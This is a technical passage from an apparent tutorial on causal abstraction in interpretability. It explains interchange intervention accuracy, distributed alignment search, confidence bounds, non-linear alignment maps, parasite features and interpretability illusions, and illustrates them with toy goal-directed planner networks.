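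For interchange interventions, the experimenter only has to supply the groups and a translation of the inputs. The rest of τ comes from running the network and the causal model on the same inputs and matching their values. This can fail if two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the variable. The merged network's unit is −1 for two inputs with opposite goals, so no function can translate its value into a goal. The exact claim therefore fails before any swaps, and the 16 swaps measure how badly it fails.

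Even a perfect IIA is a weaker condition than constructive abstraction over every possible activation, because IIA compares only outputs and an interchange intervention writes only values that some input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls constructive abstraction restricted to such values "interchange abstraction".

The restriction matters to anyone who plans to edit a goal by hand. Suppose the separate network multiplies its hidden units, *H*₁ and *H*₂, by computing |*H*₁ + *H*₂| − 1. All 16 swaps succeed because they write only +1 or −1. But if an engineer holds the goal unit at +3 to make the agent pursue red more strongly, the output is 3 when red is on the left and 1 when red is on the right. Both are positive, so the agent always goes left and reaches red only when red is on the left.

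### Grading an inexact match

Because constructive abstraction either holds or fails, Geiger and colleagues also define a graded measure based on the same comparison:

𝕊 [ Sim( τ(state of *L* under *i*), state of *H* under ω(*i*) ) ], with *i* drawn from ℙ

Anyone using it has to choose three things. Sim is a function that compares the two states and returns a number. ℙ is a probability distribution that determines which interventions to try and how often. 𝕊 is a statistic that summarises the results, such as their average or worst value. For IIA, Sim is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and 𝕊 is the average, but the user still has to choose ℙ.

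The choice of ℙ alone can determine the result. The merged network passes a goal swap exactly when the base and the source share a layout, so its IIA equals the proportion of such pairs. That proportion is 100% if only the goal varies and 0% if the layout changes in every pair. The separate network's IIA is 100% for any ℙ.

Sim determines which errors count. If Sim compares only the signs of the two outputs, the network whose first unit holds *m* + 0.1*g* has an IIA of 16/16, because its output keeps the right sign in every goal swap. If Sim is the absolute difference between the outputs, the error is 0.1 for every pair.

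The average error can also differ from the error in every individual case. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the calculation amounts to comparing the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. The two differ by 10 when there is a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, and otherwise agree. The average error is therefore 4.5, but each individual error is either 0 or 10.

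*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives a basic definition that uses the worst case. A simple model approximates a detailed one to within α if their results never differ by more than α under any intervention and any background conditions. When α is 0, the relation is exact. If the background conditions have known probabilities, the difference is averaged over them for each intervention, and the largest average is used. Another variant, for when only large errors matter, uses the probability of an error of at least some size β.

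Beckers and colleagues had a good reason to relax the worst case, since people often use an abstraction precisely to leave out rare cases. The ideal gas law, for example, may be meant only for gases in equilibrium. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't expect the heater to superheat one corner and freeze the rest, even if the average temperature is 70°F. Beckers and colleagues therefore also weight each way of carrying out an intervention by how likely it is.

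For retargeting, the most informative statistic is probably the success rate for the worst goal, averaged over layouts. Suppose a planner has ten possible goals, and goal swaps succeed in every layout for nine of them and in no layout for the tenth. The overall success rate is 90%, but the rate for the worst goal is 0%, which an engineer who wants the tenth goal needs to know. Taking the worst case over layouts as well would be too strict, because a single failure among a million layouts would also reduce the score to 0%.

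### Learning which directions to swap

Assigning whole units to variables works for the two toy planners, but a trained network may spread a variable over many units. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit holds a mixture of both inputs.

If the first hidden unit stands for the first input, then copying its value from the source (inputs 1 and 1) into the base (inputs 0 and 1) should change the answer to "true". The copied value is 0.60 and the base's second unit is 0.94, so the output stage computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". The swap fails even though the network solves the task perfectly.

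The first input actually lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34) in the space of activations. Along this direction, the base has the value 0 and the source has the value 1. To change the base's value to 1, we add (0.94, 0.34) to its activations, (−0.34, 0.94), and get (0.60, 1.28). The output is now 0.08, or "true", so the swap succeeds.

For a variable that occupies *k* directions, the same operation is:

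*h*_new = *h*_base + *R*ᵀ(*R* *h*_source − *R* *h*_base)

Here *h* is a layer's vector of activations, and *R* is a matrix whose *k* rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. Multiplying by *R* gives the components of both vectors along these directions, and multiplying by its transpose, *R*ᵀ, turns the difference between those components back into a vector of activations. The part of the base's activations perpendicular to the *k* directions doesn't change.

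Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the directions. The experimenter chooses a layer and a value of *k*. For each swap in a set of training pairs, the causal model supplies the correct output. Gradient descent then adjusts *R* to bring the network's outputs after the swaps as close as possible to the correct ones. The network's weights and the causal model's rules stay fixed, so only the alignment changes.

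Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network trained to answer "true" when two pairs of objects both match or both don't. The natural causal model has an intermediate variable for each pair, which records whether that pair matches. In the network's first layer, DAS found directions with an IIA of up to 1.00. A search through groups of individual neurons reached 0.60, and the neurons closest to the learned directions reached 0.73. Chance was 0.50. These scores were measured on the same input pairs used to train the rotation, so they show that suitable directions exist for those inputs. Testing the directions on new input pairs would be a stronger test.

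By the third layer, the best score for the same causal model had dropped to 0.53, as one would expect if the network had already combined the two comparisons into an answer. A planner might likewise represent its goal separately in an early layer and merge it with the predictions later, so a claim of separation has to specify the layer.

A second search within the learned directions can show whether a variable has parts. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found 256 directions that seemed to encode whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But a search within them found directions for the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The network was storing the two words separately and had not yet computed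 the relation between them. In the network that compared pairs of objects, the equivalent search did no better than chance, so that network had stored the result of the comparison.

The separate network at the fork is like BERT in this respect. Its two hidden units together match a scored plan, but a second search would split them into a prediction and a goal. The merged network's single unit could not be split. A second search is therefore a natural next experiment when a planner scores perfectly on a coarse model.

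DAS requires the experimenter to choose *k*, and usually to repeat the search at many places in the network. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removed the search over *k* by learning the number of directions along with the rotation, and applied the method to Alpaca, a language model. *PLOT* (2026) narrows down where to search by comparing the effects of changing the causal model's variables with those of changing different parts of the network. Researchers still use DAS on large models. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts. A learned alignment can score well by exploiting a spurious pathway, a problem that *Parasite Features* (2026) examines.

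### What a middling score means

If 70% of swaps succeed, the causal model may be right for some inputs and wrong for others, or it may be somewhat wrong for all of them. The two cases call for different responses, but interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) alone does not distinguish them.

A variant of the separate network shows how a uniform error can produce an intermediate score. Its first unit holds *m* + 0.6*g*, its second holds *g*, and the output stage multiplies them and subtracts 0.6. Because *g* × *g* = 1, the extra 0.6 cancels and the output is *m* × *g* for every input. After a swap that changes the goal, *g* × *g*′ is −1, and the output is *m* × *g*′ − 1.2. The output is 1.2 too low in all eight pairs where the goal changes, but this reverses the action only in the four where the agent should go left. IIA is therefore 12/16, or 75%.

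The merged network's output, by contrast, is exactly right in eight pairs and off by 2 in the other eight. Measuring the size of the errors reveals this difference, which counting them would hide. The difference matters because an engineer who flips the goal in the 75% network can repair it by adding 1.2 to the output, but adding a constant would not repair the merged network.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied causal models that are correct for only some inputs. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, and it learned to answer all 1,000 possible inputs correctly. They then used distributed alignment search (DAS) at each layer to look for the individual numbers, the sum of each pair and the total.

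Pîslar and colleagues could find each number separately through layer 4, but only the complete sum at layer 11. In the layers between, the separate numbers and the partial sums all had middling scores. The complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, but copying it carries over the whole answer, so the researchers call that causal model trivial. It resembles the scored plan at the fork.

Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs, so they assigned different causal models to different inputs. For each causal model, they drew a graph with the inputs as points. The connection between two inputs has a weight of 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one and 0 if it works in neither. An algorithm collects as many inputs as it can from each graph, starting with the best-connected, while keeping the average weight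 above a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest of these sets to the corresponding causal model, then repeats with the remaining inputs. Inputs that fit none of the informative models go to the trivial one.

They define the strength of an explanation as the proportion of inputs that an informative model covers. Requiring a higher IIA usually reduces this proportion. They measured the trade-off on a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. When every swap had to succeed, individual causal models covered at most half of the inputs at layer 10, while one combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, each individual model covered all the inputs, so combining them didn't increase coverage. Using only the 80% threshold would therefore have hidden the differences between inputs.

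*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) develops a related method, which looks for sets of inputs on which every swap succeeds. Such a set supports a claim of separation only if layout and goal vary independently within it. For example, the merged network passes every goal swap among inputs with red on the left, and every goal swap among inputs with blue on the left. It fails only on swaps between the two groups, so testing either group alone would make the network look perfectly separated.

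### How many swaps are enough

The fork is small enough to test completely, but the number of swaps grows quickly with the number of inputs. A version of the object-comparison task with three shapes and four positions has 81 inputs and 6,561 possible swaps for each variable. There are 531,441 ways to swap both variables at once from two different sources. For a real planner, researchers have to test a sample of swaps, so the IIA they report is an estimate.

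Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA as the average over a whole population of inputs and interventions, which researchers have to specify before they can estimate it. If they test *n* randomly drawn swaps, then with 95% confidence the true value lies within

√(ln(40) / 2*n*)

of the observed one. For 100 swaps the margin is about 14 percentage points, and a margin of 5 points takes 738 swaps. A planner that passes 60 of 100 swaps on a two-way choice could therefore have a true IIA of 50%, which is chance.

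This formula assumes that the researchers fixed *n* in advance. In practice, people often check the results as they come in and stop when the score looks good, which gives them many chances to be misled by luck. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that hold at every sample size at once, so researchers can check as often as they like and stop at any time. The simplest kind has a wider margin as a result, about 26 points instead of 14 after 100 swaps.

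A more efficient kind uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of the true average, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the result of each swap, at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the researchers can reject the value if the gambler reaches 20. The method rejects wrong values quickly when the results vary little, as they do when nearly every swap succeeds.

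Asiaee compared the two methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits with more than 98% accuracy. Each simplified model kept only some of the 512 units in the network's second hidden layer. In each test, every retained unit had a fixed probability of receiving its activation from another image. At a probability of 0.1, the model with the 256 most variable units had an estimated IIA of 99.0%. The betting method needed 64 tests to establish that the true value was at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,141.

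At a swap probability of 0.5, the same simplified model scored only 68.9%, and none of the models that left out units could be shown to reach 90%. Only the distribution of interventions had changed, not the network or the simplified model. A reported IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that distribution, even if its margin of error is narrow.

The choice of tests may also change during an experiment, because a researcher who has found some failures will naturally look for more like them. A plain average of the results is then too low. Suppose someone testing the merged network notices that it fails when the layouts differ, and then draws such pairs 80% of the time instead of 50%. The raw score falls from 50% to 20%. To correct it, the researcher multiplies each result by the pair's intended probability divided by its actual probability. Pairs with the same layout then count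 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, and the expected score is 0.2 × 2.5 = 50% again.

Large weights make the estimate less precise, so Asiaee limits them by drawing a fraction α of the tests from the search for failures and the rest from the original distribution. No result can then have a weight above 1/(1 − α), which is about 1.43 when α is 0.3.

The targeted search didn't save any tests on average in the digit experiments, in which Asiaee ran each method five times. A search that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 tests to show that a poor model's IIA was below 70%, compared with 88 for ordinary random sampling. With only five runs, that difference may be due to chance. To show that a borderline model's IIA was at least 90%, the search needed a median of 3,800 tests, compared with 1,217 for random sampling. The weighting is still useful for investigating failures and reporting an unbiased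 score from the same tests.

Searching over many alignments adds another source of error, because the best of many scores is likely to be partly luck. Someone who tries DAS on 12 layers with three values of *k* has 36 scores to choose from. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 36. With 738 fresh swaps for each alignment, this widens the margin from 5 to about 7 percentage points, and the margin remains valid even if the researcher picks the highest score.

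## How far the result depends on the basis and the level of description

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends on both the network and the way it is read. Reading the separate network along slightly wrong axes can lower the score even though the weights stay the same. A very flexible reading can give even an untrained network a perfect score.

### Reading the separate network along tilted axes

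The hidden layer of the separate network holds the point (*m*, *g*), so the goal lies along the axis (0, 1). Suppose an experimenter looks for it along (−sin θ, cos θ), an axis at an angle θ to the true one. After a goal swap along this axis, with (*m*, *g*) as the base and (*m*′, *g*′) as the source, the two hidden units are:

*H*₁ = *m* + sin²θ (*m*′ − *m*) − sin θ cos θ (*g*′ − *g*)

*H*₂ = *g* + cos²θ (*g*′ − *g*) − sin θ cos θ (*m*′ − *m*)

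The output stage multiplies them, and the causal model predicts the action *m* × *g*′. Since *m* and *g* are each +1 or −1, the product simplifies to one expression for each kind of pair:

| Source compared with base | Correct action | Output after the tilted swap | Sign is correct for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same layout, same goal | *mg* | *mg* | every θ |
| Same layout, other goal | −*mg* | −cos 2θ (*mg* + sin 2θ) | θ below 45° |
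| Other layout, same goal | *mg* | cos 2θ (*mg* + sin 2θ) | θ below 45° |
| Other layout, other goal | −*mg* | −*mg* cos 4θ | θ below 22.5° |

Each row covers four of the 16 pairs. Below 22.5 degrees, every swap succeeds and IIA is 100%. Between 22.5 and 45 degrees, the four pairs in the last row fail, which leaves 75%. At exactly 45 degrees, the eight pairs in the middle rows tie, with an output of 0. If we count half of these ties as correct, IIA is 8/16, or 50%.

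The merged network, which has no separate goal, scores 50%. The network whose units hold (*m* + *g*)/√2 and (*m* − *g*)/√2 also scores 50% when its units are tested one at a time, but its goal is perfectly separate, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises its score to 100%. Someone who saw only the two 50% scores could not tell which network had a separate goal.

A perfect score doesn't identify the right axis either, because every tilt below 22.5 degrees gives a perfect score. The size of the output is more sensitive to tilt. At 20 degrees, the output for pairs in the last row has the right sign but only about 17% of its proper size, since cos 80° is about 0.17.

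No single angle is safe for every network. The tiny network that Geiger, Wu and colleagues built to output "true" only when both inputs are 1 has a tilt of 20 degrees, which would cause no errors at the fork. Yet if we copy its first hidden unit as though it held the first input, one swap fails among the 16 possible pairs. The two cases differ in their margins. When both inputs are 1, the network clears its threshold by only 0.08, so a small misreading can change the answer, whereas the outputs at the fork are a full unit away from 0.

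### Three views of where a network keeps its information

A rotation loses no information, so an experimenter can search over rotations for the best axes, but this search assumes that the information lies along straight axes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three hypotheses about this.

Under the privileged-basis hypothesis, single neurons are the natural axes. Most of the evidence for this is indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with individual neurons. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept can occupy any direction or flat subspace of a layer's activations. Under the non-linear hypothesis, a concept can occupy a curved region. For example, language models seem to place the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix.

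Each hypothesis about how the network encodes information allows a different class of alignment maps. If neurons are privileged, the map only has to assign units to variables. If concepts are encoded linearly, it may also rotate the layer, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does. If they can be encoded nonlinearly, the map can be any invertible function. A researcher who picks a class of maps therefore assumes the corresponding hypothesis before running any swaps.

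### Is a split at one level real?

The level of description raises a similar question. Both toy networks fit the coarse causal model, which has a single scored plan between input and output, but only the separate network fits the fine model with *m* and *g*. It is unclear whether the split in the fine model is a fact about the network or a product of the decision to look for it.

There is a good case that some levels of description are privileged. Geiger and colleagues compare a trained network to the weather or an economy, where many small variables interact but a few large ones can capture what matters. The system, rather than the researcher, determines which large variables do this. In the separate network, *m* and *g* predict all 16 goal swaps by one short rule, and most other pairs of quantities would not.

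One can derive the coarse model from the fine one by merging *m* and *g* into a single variable with four values and then treating the values with the same product as one. One cannot derive the fine model from the coarse one, because the agent could want either colour when the score is +1. Someone who knew only the coarse model of the separate network would miss an edit that works.

There is no obvious level of description at which to stop. We could give the agent two goal variables, one for the value it assigns to red and one for the value it assigns to blue. The separate network fails this finer model because it merges the two variables into a single goal unit, which stores only which colour the agent prefers. An engineer could not use that unit to set the value of red to zero while keeping the value of blue negative.

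The choice of layer matters in the same way. The merged network receives *m* and *g* as separate inputs, so a description that starts at the input would show them as separate there too. As Geiger and colleagues point out, people look for a higher level of description because they can't understand the weights directly. The choice of level therefore depends partly on what people can understand.

The researcher's purpose determines which model to test. The coarse model is enough for predicting the agent's moves, but retargeting the agent requires the fine model, which has a goal variable. Once the researcher has fixed the variables and the permitted alignment maps, whether the network passes the swaps doesn't depend on that purpose. If the maps are left open, the result can be misleading.

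### With unrestricted maps, any algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues proved that if alignment maps can be any invertible functions, every algorithm fits every network under fairly mild conditions. Here an algorithm is a causal model that gives the right answers for the task. Fitting means that every interchange intervention succeeds. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
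2. Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The separate network meets all five for an algorithm with one intermediate variable, and it illustrates how the proof works. If the four inputs are numbered 1 to 4, the alignment map translates the activations for input *k* into the code (*k*, *k*), so each coordinate alone identifies the input. The second coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable, whatever that variable is. Replacing input 2's second coordinate with input 3's produces the code (2, 3).

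No ordinary input has this code, so we can have the map translate it back into any activations not already in use. If the algorithm now outputs left, we choose (23, 1). The network multiplies 23 by 1, gets a positive number and goes left. If the algorithm outputs right, we choose (23, −1). The same method works for all 12 pairs of different inputs, so every swap succeeds. This is true whether the variable is the goal, the prediction or something pointless, such as whether *m* and *g* are both +1.

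The general proof follows the same plan, one layer at a time. Because the activations always determine the input, the map can give every input a code in which each coordinate identifies that input. The unused coordinate carries the values of earlier variables forward. A swap creates a mixed code that determines the algorithm's answer. The map sends this code to activations that make the rest of the network give that answer. There are always enough such activations, because there are only countably many mixed codes and uncountably many activations lead to each output.

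In effect, the map is a lookup table containing the correct result of every swap. The network only has to be able to produce each output. A perfect IIA with such a map is therefore no evidence of how the network works.

### Why the merged network escapes, and how easily it stops escaping

This trick does not work on the merged network. Its hidden unit has the same value for inputs with opposite goals, so no map can give those inputs different codes.

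Every alignment map, however complicated, gets exactly 8 of the 16 pairs correct. The unit has two possible values in the base and two in the source, which divides the pairs into four groups of four. Within a group, the network's state after the swap is always the same, so its action is too. But the correct action, *m* × *g*′, is left for two pairs in each group and right for the other two, so the network's action is correct for exactly two of the four.

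A small change to the network can remove this protection. If we add a second hidden unit that stores *g* but has no connection to the output, the network behaves as before. Its hidden units now hold *p* and *g*, where *p* = *m* × *g*, and only *p* affects the action. Copying *g* from another run has no effect, and copying *p* still succeeds half the time.

An alignment map that multiplies the units turns (*p*, *g*) into (*p* × *g*, *g*), which equals (*m*, *g*) because *g* × *g* = 1. The map is invertible if it leaves points with a zero in the second unit unchanged. If we replace *g* with *g*′ and apply the inverse map, the first unit becomes *m* × *g*′, which is the correct action. All 16 swaps succeed, so the merged network now looks perfectly separate.

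The map undoes the network's multiplication and then redoes it with the new goal. To make this agent pursue blue, the edit has to set the first unit to −1 when blue is on the right and +1 when it is on the left, so computing the edit requires locating the blue item. In the separate network, one setting of the goal unit works for both layouts.

Large networks are more like the version with the spare unit. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, almost surely gives different inputs different activations in every layer when its weights are random and rounding is ignored. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

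### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: those that select individual neurons, rotations as in DAS, and non-linear maps made from small invertible neural networks.

The first task, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues had also used, was to compare two pairs of objects. With rotations, the variables for the two comparisons again became hard to find by the third layer. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. So the drop with rotations shows that the comparisons are no longer available along straight axes in the third layer, but the information may still be present. On a network with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80%.

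The results for language models were more extreme. In indirect object identification, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to the other person, the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second.

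Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores at every step they tested, including the start. These swaps can't have shown how the model solves the task, because the untrained model doesn't solve it.

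Even the non-linear maps stayed near 50% accuracy for an algorithm that simply stores the first object in the comparison task. When the researchers cut the training set from 1,280,000 swaps to 1,000, a map could fit more than 99% of the smaller set, so the larger set was probably too large for the map to memorise.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network uses but encodes non-linearly, while a good score is uninformative if they allow any map at all. They have no principled way to choose a point between these extremes.

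### Why linear maps are not safe either

Restricting the maps to linear ones rules out the lookup table, but a linear map can still produce a misleading score in a simpler way. *Parasite Features* describes a network in which one direction detects a property of the input and another, unrelated direction steers the output. An alignment map can join the two into a "parasite feature", so that copying the property from another input appears to cause the change in output.

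For a variable that occupies one direction, a swap under any invertible linear map has the form:

*h*_new = *h*_base + [*r* · (*h*_source − *h*_base)] *w*

A linear map can use the vector *r* to read the difference between the two inputs along the detecting direction, and *w* to write it along the steering direction, amplified as much as needed. The theorem in *Parasite Features* shows that this works on every pair if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the detecting direction, relative to the spread within each group.

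A rotation has less freedom than a general linear map because it forces *r* and *w* to be the same vector, but it can still use a diagonal between the detecting and steering directions. Suppose these directions are perpendicular, the detecting coordinate is −5 for one group of inputs and +5 for the other, and the steering coordinate always lies between −1 and +1. A swap between the groups along the diagonal moves the steering coordinate by half of the difference between them, which is between 4 and 6 and more than enough to change the output. A rotation therefore needs a wider gap between the groups than a general linear map does, but it can still change the output in this way.

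The first case study deliberately looked for a rule that English does not have and a competent model should not contain. The researchers tried to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, so that "the man" would lead to "is" and "the woman" to "are". Their maps added only a linear transformation of two coordinates to a rotation. In the language model Pythia-1B, swaps with these maps strongly affected the verb in unseen sentences.

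The same thing happened in other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best of these maps changed the odds between singular and plural by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for the best plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both the plain rotation and the larger class of maps changed the odds by a factor of about 12, which may mean that rotations can find parasites in that model too.

The second case study is more worrying because the variable was plausible. A model adding 27 and 64 might keep a variable for whether the last digits carry a one. Setting this variable to "no carry" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work on Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right, had failed to find this variable using rotations. Searching with the slightly larger class of maps found it at layer 20.

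Two checks suggest that the model was not using the two dimensions that the map had found for the carry. First, removing them lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence but not proof, because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one. Second, the researchers trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. These variables make no sense arithmetically, yet each reached at least 96.6%. Since the carry can appear to control these changes too, its apparent control over a change of 10 is not good evidence that the model uses it.

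A false goal variable could arise in the same way. In the merged network with a spare unit, *g* detects the goal and *p* controls the action, but nothing connects them after the hidden layer. A linear map can add the change in *g* to *p*, so that the first unit becomes *p* + *g*′ − *g*. If red is on the left in the base, this equals *g*′, which is the correct action, and all eight swaps succeed. If red is on the right, the swap fails whenever the goal changes. In total, 12 of the 16 swaps succeed, or 75%.

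The separate network also scores 75% when it is read along an axis tilted by 30 degrees. A better axis would reveal a genuine goal variable in that network, but the other network has none. If the experimenter happened to use only base inputs with red on the left, the false goal variable would score 100%.

A real planner has more features that could lead to such a mistake. It may represent a colour that has no influence on its choices, and it will have directions that push it toward one move or another. If objects of that colour tend to lie on one side in the test mazes, a map that combines the colour with those directions could appear to identify a goal.

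### Interpretability illusions

*Parasite Features* summarises an existing dispute about a narrower version of this problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2024) described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap changes the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. One direction distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output. Another is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary between ordinary inputs but would affect the output if it did.

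For example, suppose one unit stores the goal as −1 or +1 but has no effect on the rest of the network, and another unit is always 0 but would change the action if it rose. Copying the component along the diagonal from a source at (1, 0) into a base at (−1, 0) produces (0, 1). The second unit is now 1, so the action changes. The copy makes the goal appear to control the action, although the network never passes information along this route by itself.

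Wu and colleagues replied that a swap can be valid even if it involves directions that don't affect the output. Suppose a network stores its goal in two units, as (*g*, *g*), and later layers read only the first. The natural axis for the goal is again the diagonal, which lies partly along the second unit, but swapping along it still copies a real goal variable. They also argued that some illusions come from how researchers evaluate swaps, and that whether these count as illusions depends on how one defines causation. Atticus Geiger was a co-author of both papers.

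Wu and colleagues seem right that directions without an effect are too common to be a reliable warning sign. A more useful test is whether the steering part varies with the goal in ordinary runs. In the network that stores (*g*, *g*), the unit that drives the action varies with the goal, whereas the dormant unit in the illusion never does. But this test can't detect every parasite feature, because a parasite's steering direction may be active in ordinary runs. For instance, the direction that makes a verb plural is active whenever the subject is plural. It is parasitic because the model does not set it according to gender.

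### More than one explanation can fit

Even without a spurious pathway, more than one explanation can score well. Sutter and colleagues report that Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it.

Some of this variety is harmless, such as the coarse causal model or a goal stored with its sign reversed. The tilted axes are slightly more serious, because every tilt below 22.5 degrees gives a perfect IIA even though the corresponding edits differ in strength and some barely work.

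The variety matters most when two explanations with equally good scores predict different results for an edit that nobody has tried. For example, the merged network with a spare unit appears to have a separate goal under the multiplying map, but a direct test of the spare unit shows that the stored goal has no effect. An engineer who believed the map and simply wrote a new goal into that unit would see no change in behaviour. When several alignments pass, it is therefore worth running an intervention for which they predict different results.

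### Controls on the alignment map

One safeguard is to limit how complex the map can be and to report the score at each level of complexity. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Sutter and colleagues found that the complexity needed for a perfect score fell during training. An eight-layer map succeeded from the start, one- and two-layer maps succeeded only later, and linear maps came close only after training had finished. This suggests that training made the variable easier to read, which no single score could have shown.

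It is unclear how complex a map between a network and an algorithm can acceptably be. Researchers had the same argument earlier about probes, since a powerful probe can learn a concept that the network does not represent in any useful way. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or how long a description it needs, but never agreed on a standard. Allowing only linear maps does not settle the question either. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

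A more concrete baseline is to repeat the whole search on an untrained network, with the same architecture and random weights, and compare the scores. In the experiments on indirect object identification, both scores were about 100% with the most complex maps, so the score did not distinguish the trained network from the untrained one. The baseline is less useful against parasite features, because these may depend on directions that form only in training. For example, an untrained model probably lacks the direction for plural verbs that a trained model has.

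Testing on new inputs also helps, but only if they differ from the training inputs in the right respect. Sutter and colleagues always tested the map on sentences they had not trained it on, and untrained models still reached 100%. When they also used different names in training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, so the earlier map had apparently relied on particular names. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map reasonably well.

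New positions in familiar mazes would be a weak test for a planner. Holding out whole layouts, and combinations of layout and goal, would be better. If the goal variable ranges over many objects, some of those should be held out too.

Parasite features can survive even a strict test of this kind. Another experiment in *Parasite Features* made the topic of a review, food or entertainment, appear to control whether Llama called it positive or negative. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives that had not occurred in training, but swapping the topic still made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other.

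The checks from the carry experiment are better suited to this problem. A researcher can try to align variables that the network could not sensibly have, and distrust any class of maps that can align them. For a planner, one might try to fit a map under which an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a wall, determines which object the agent pursues. If this map scores as well as the one for the supposed goal variable, the score for the goal is not informative.

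The researchers also plotted how the output changes across the plane that the map had found. For genuine agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the parasites, both groups lay in the region where the output did not change, and the direction separating them was perpendicular to the direction that steered the output. If a planner has a genuine goal variable, runs in which the agent pursues blue should likewise lie in the region that makes it pursue blue.

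### Does training favour particular axes?

The choice of axes would be less arbitrary if training favoured some over others. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that training does this when the task is hard and the network is no larger than it needs to be. Their work is about comparing artificial networks with brains, but the mathematics applies to any two networks with similar layers.

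Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map, possibly with a constant added, turns one layer's activations into the other's. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one layer matches one unit in the other, ignoring the units' order and scale. Rotating one layer's activations preserves weak alignment but usually destroys strong alignment.

Under the theorem, weak alignment in two adjacent layers implies strong alignment in the earlier one, for every unit that the task uses. Between the layers, a common type of unit called a ReLU passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so its output has a kink where its input crosses 0. Linear maps cannot create or remove kinks. If one linear map matches the networks before the ReLUs and another matches them afterwards, the kinks must line up, and each kink belongs to a particular unit.

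The proportion of units that match is at least:

(smallest number of used units with which any such network can solve the task) / (number of units in the layer)

If a task needs 80 used units, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% of the units match in a layer of 100, but only 8% in a layer of 1,000. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for networks with a lot of spare capacity, which also leaves more unused directions available to alignment maps. Yamins and Nayebi also have a version for approximate matches and a result that extends alignment in the last layer back through earlier layers.

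Even where training favours certain axes, they need not be the ones we would name. The separate network can multiply *m* and *g* by computing |*m* + *g*| − 1, which needs two ReLUs, one receiving *m* + *g* and the other −(*m* + *g*). Both have their kink at *m* + *g* = 0, so the computation singles out the sum of prediction and goal, an axis 45 degrees from the goal. Swapping along this axis would give an IIA of 50%, although the network stores the goal separately one layer earlier.

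## Measuring the overlap with information theory

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stays at 100% when an experimenter reads the separate network along axes tilted by less than 22.5 degrees, even though the axis attributed to search partly encodes the goal at any such tilt. Information theory can measure this overlap in bits from recorded activations alone.

### Entropy and mutual information at the fork

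Let *M* and *G* be the layout and the goal, treated as random variables with the values *m* and *g*, and let all four combinations be equally common. The entropy of a variable *X* is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(*X*) = −Σ p(*x*) log₂ p(*x*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and so do *M* and *G*. Together they have 2 bits.

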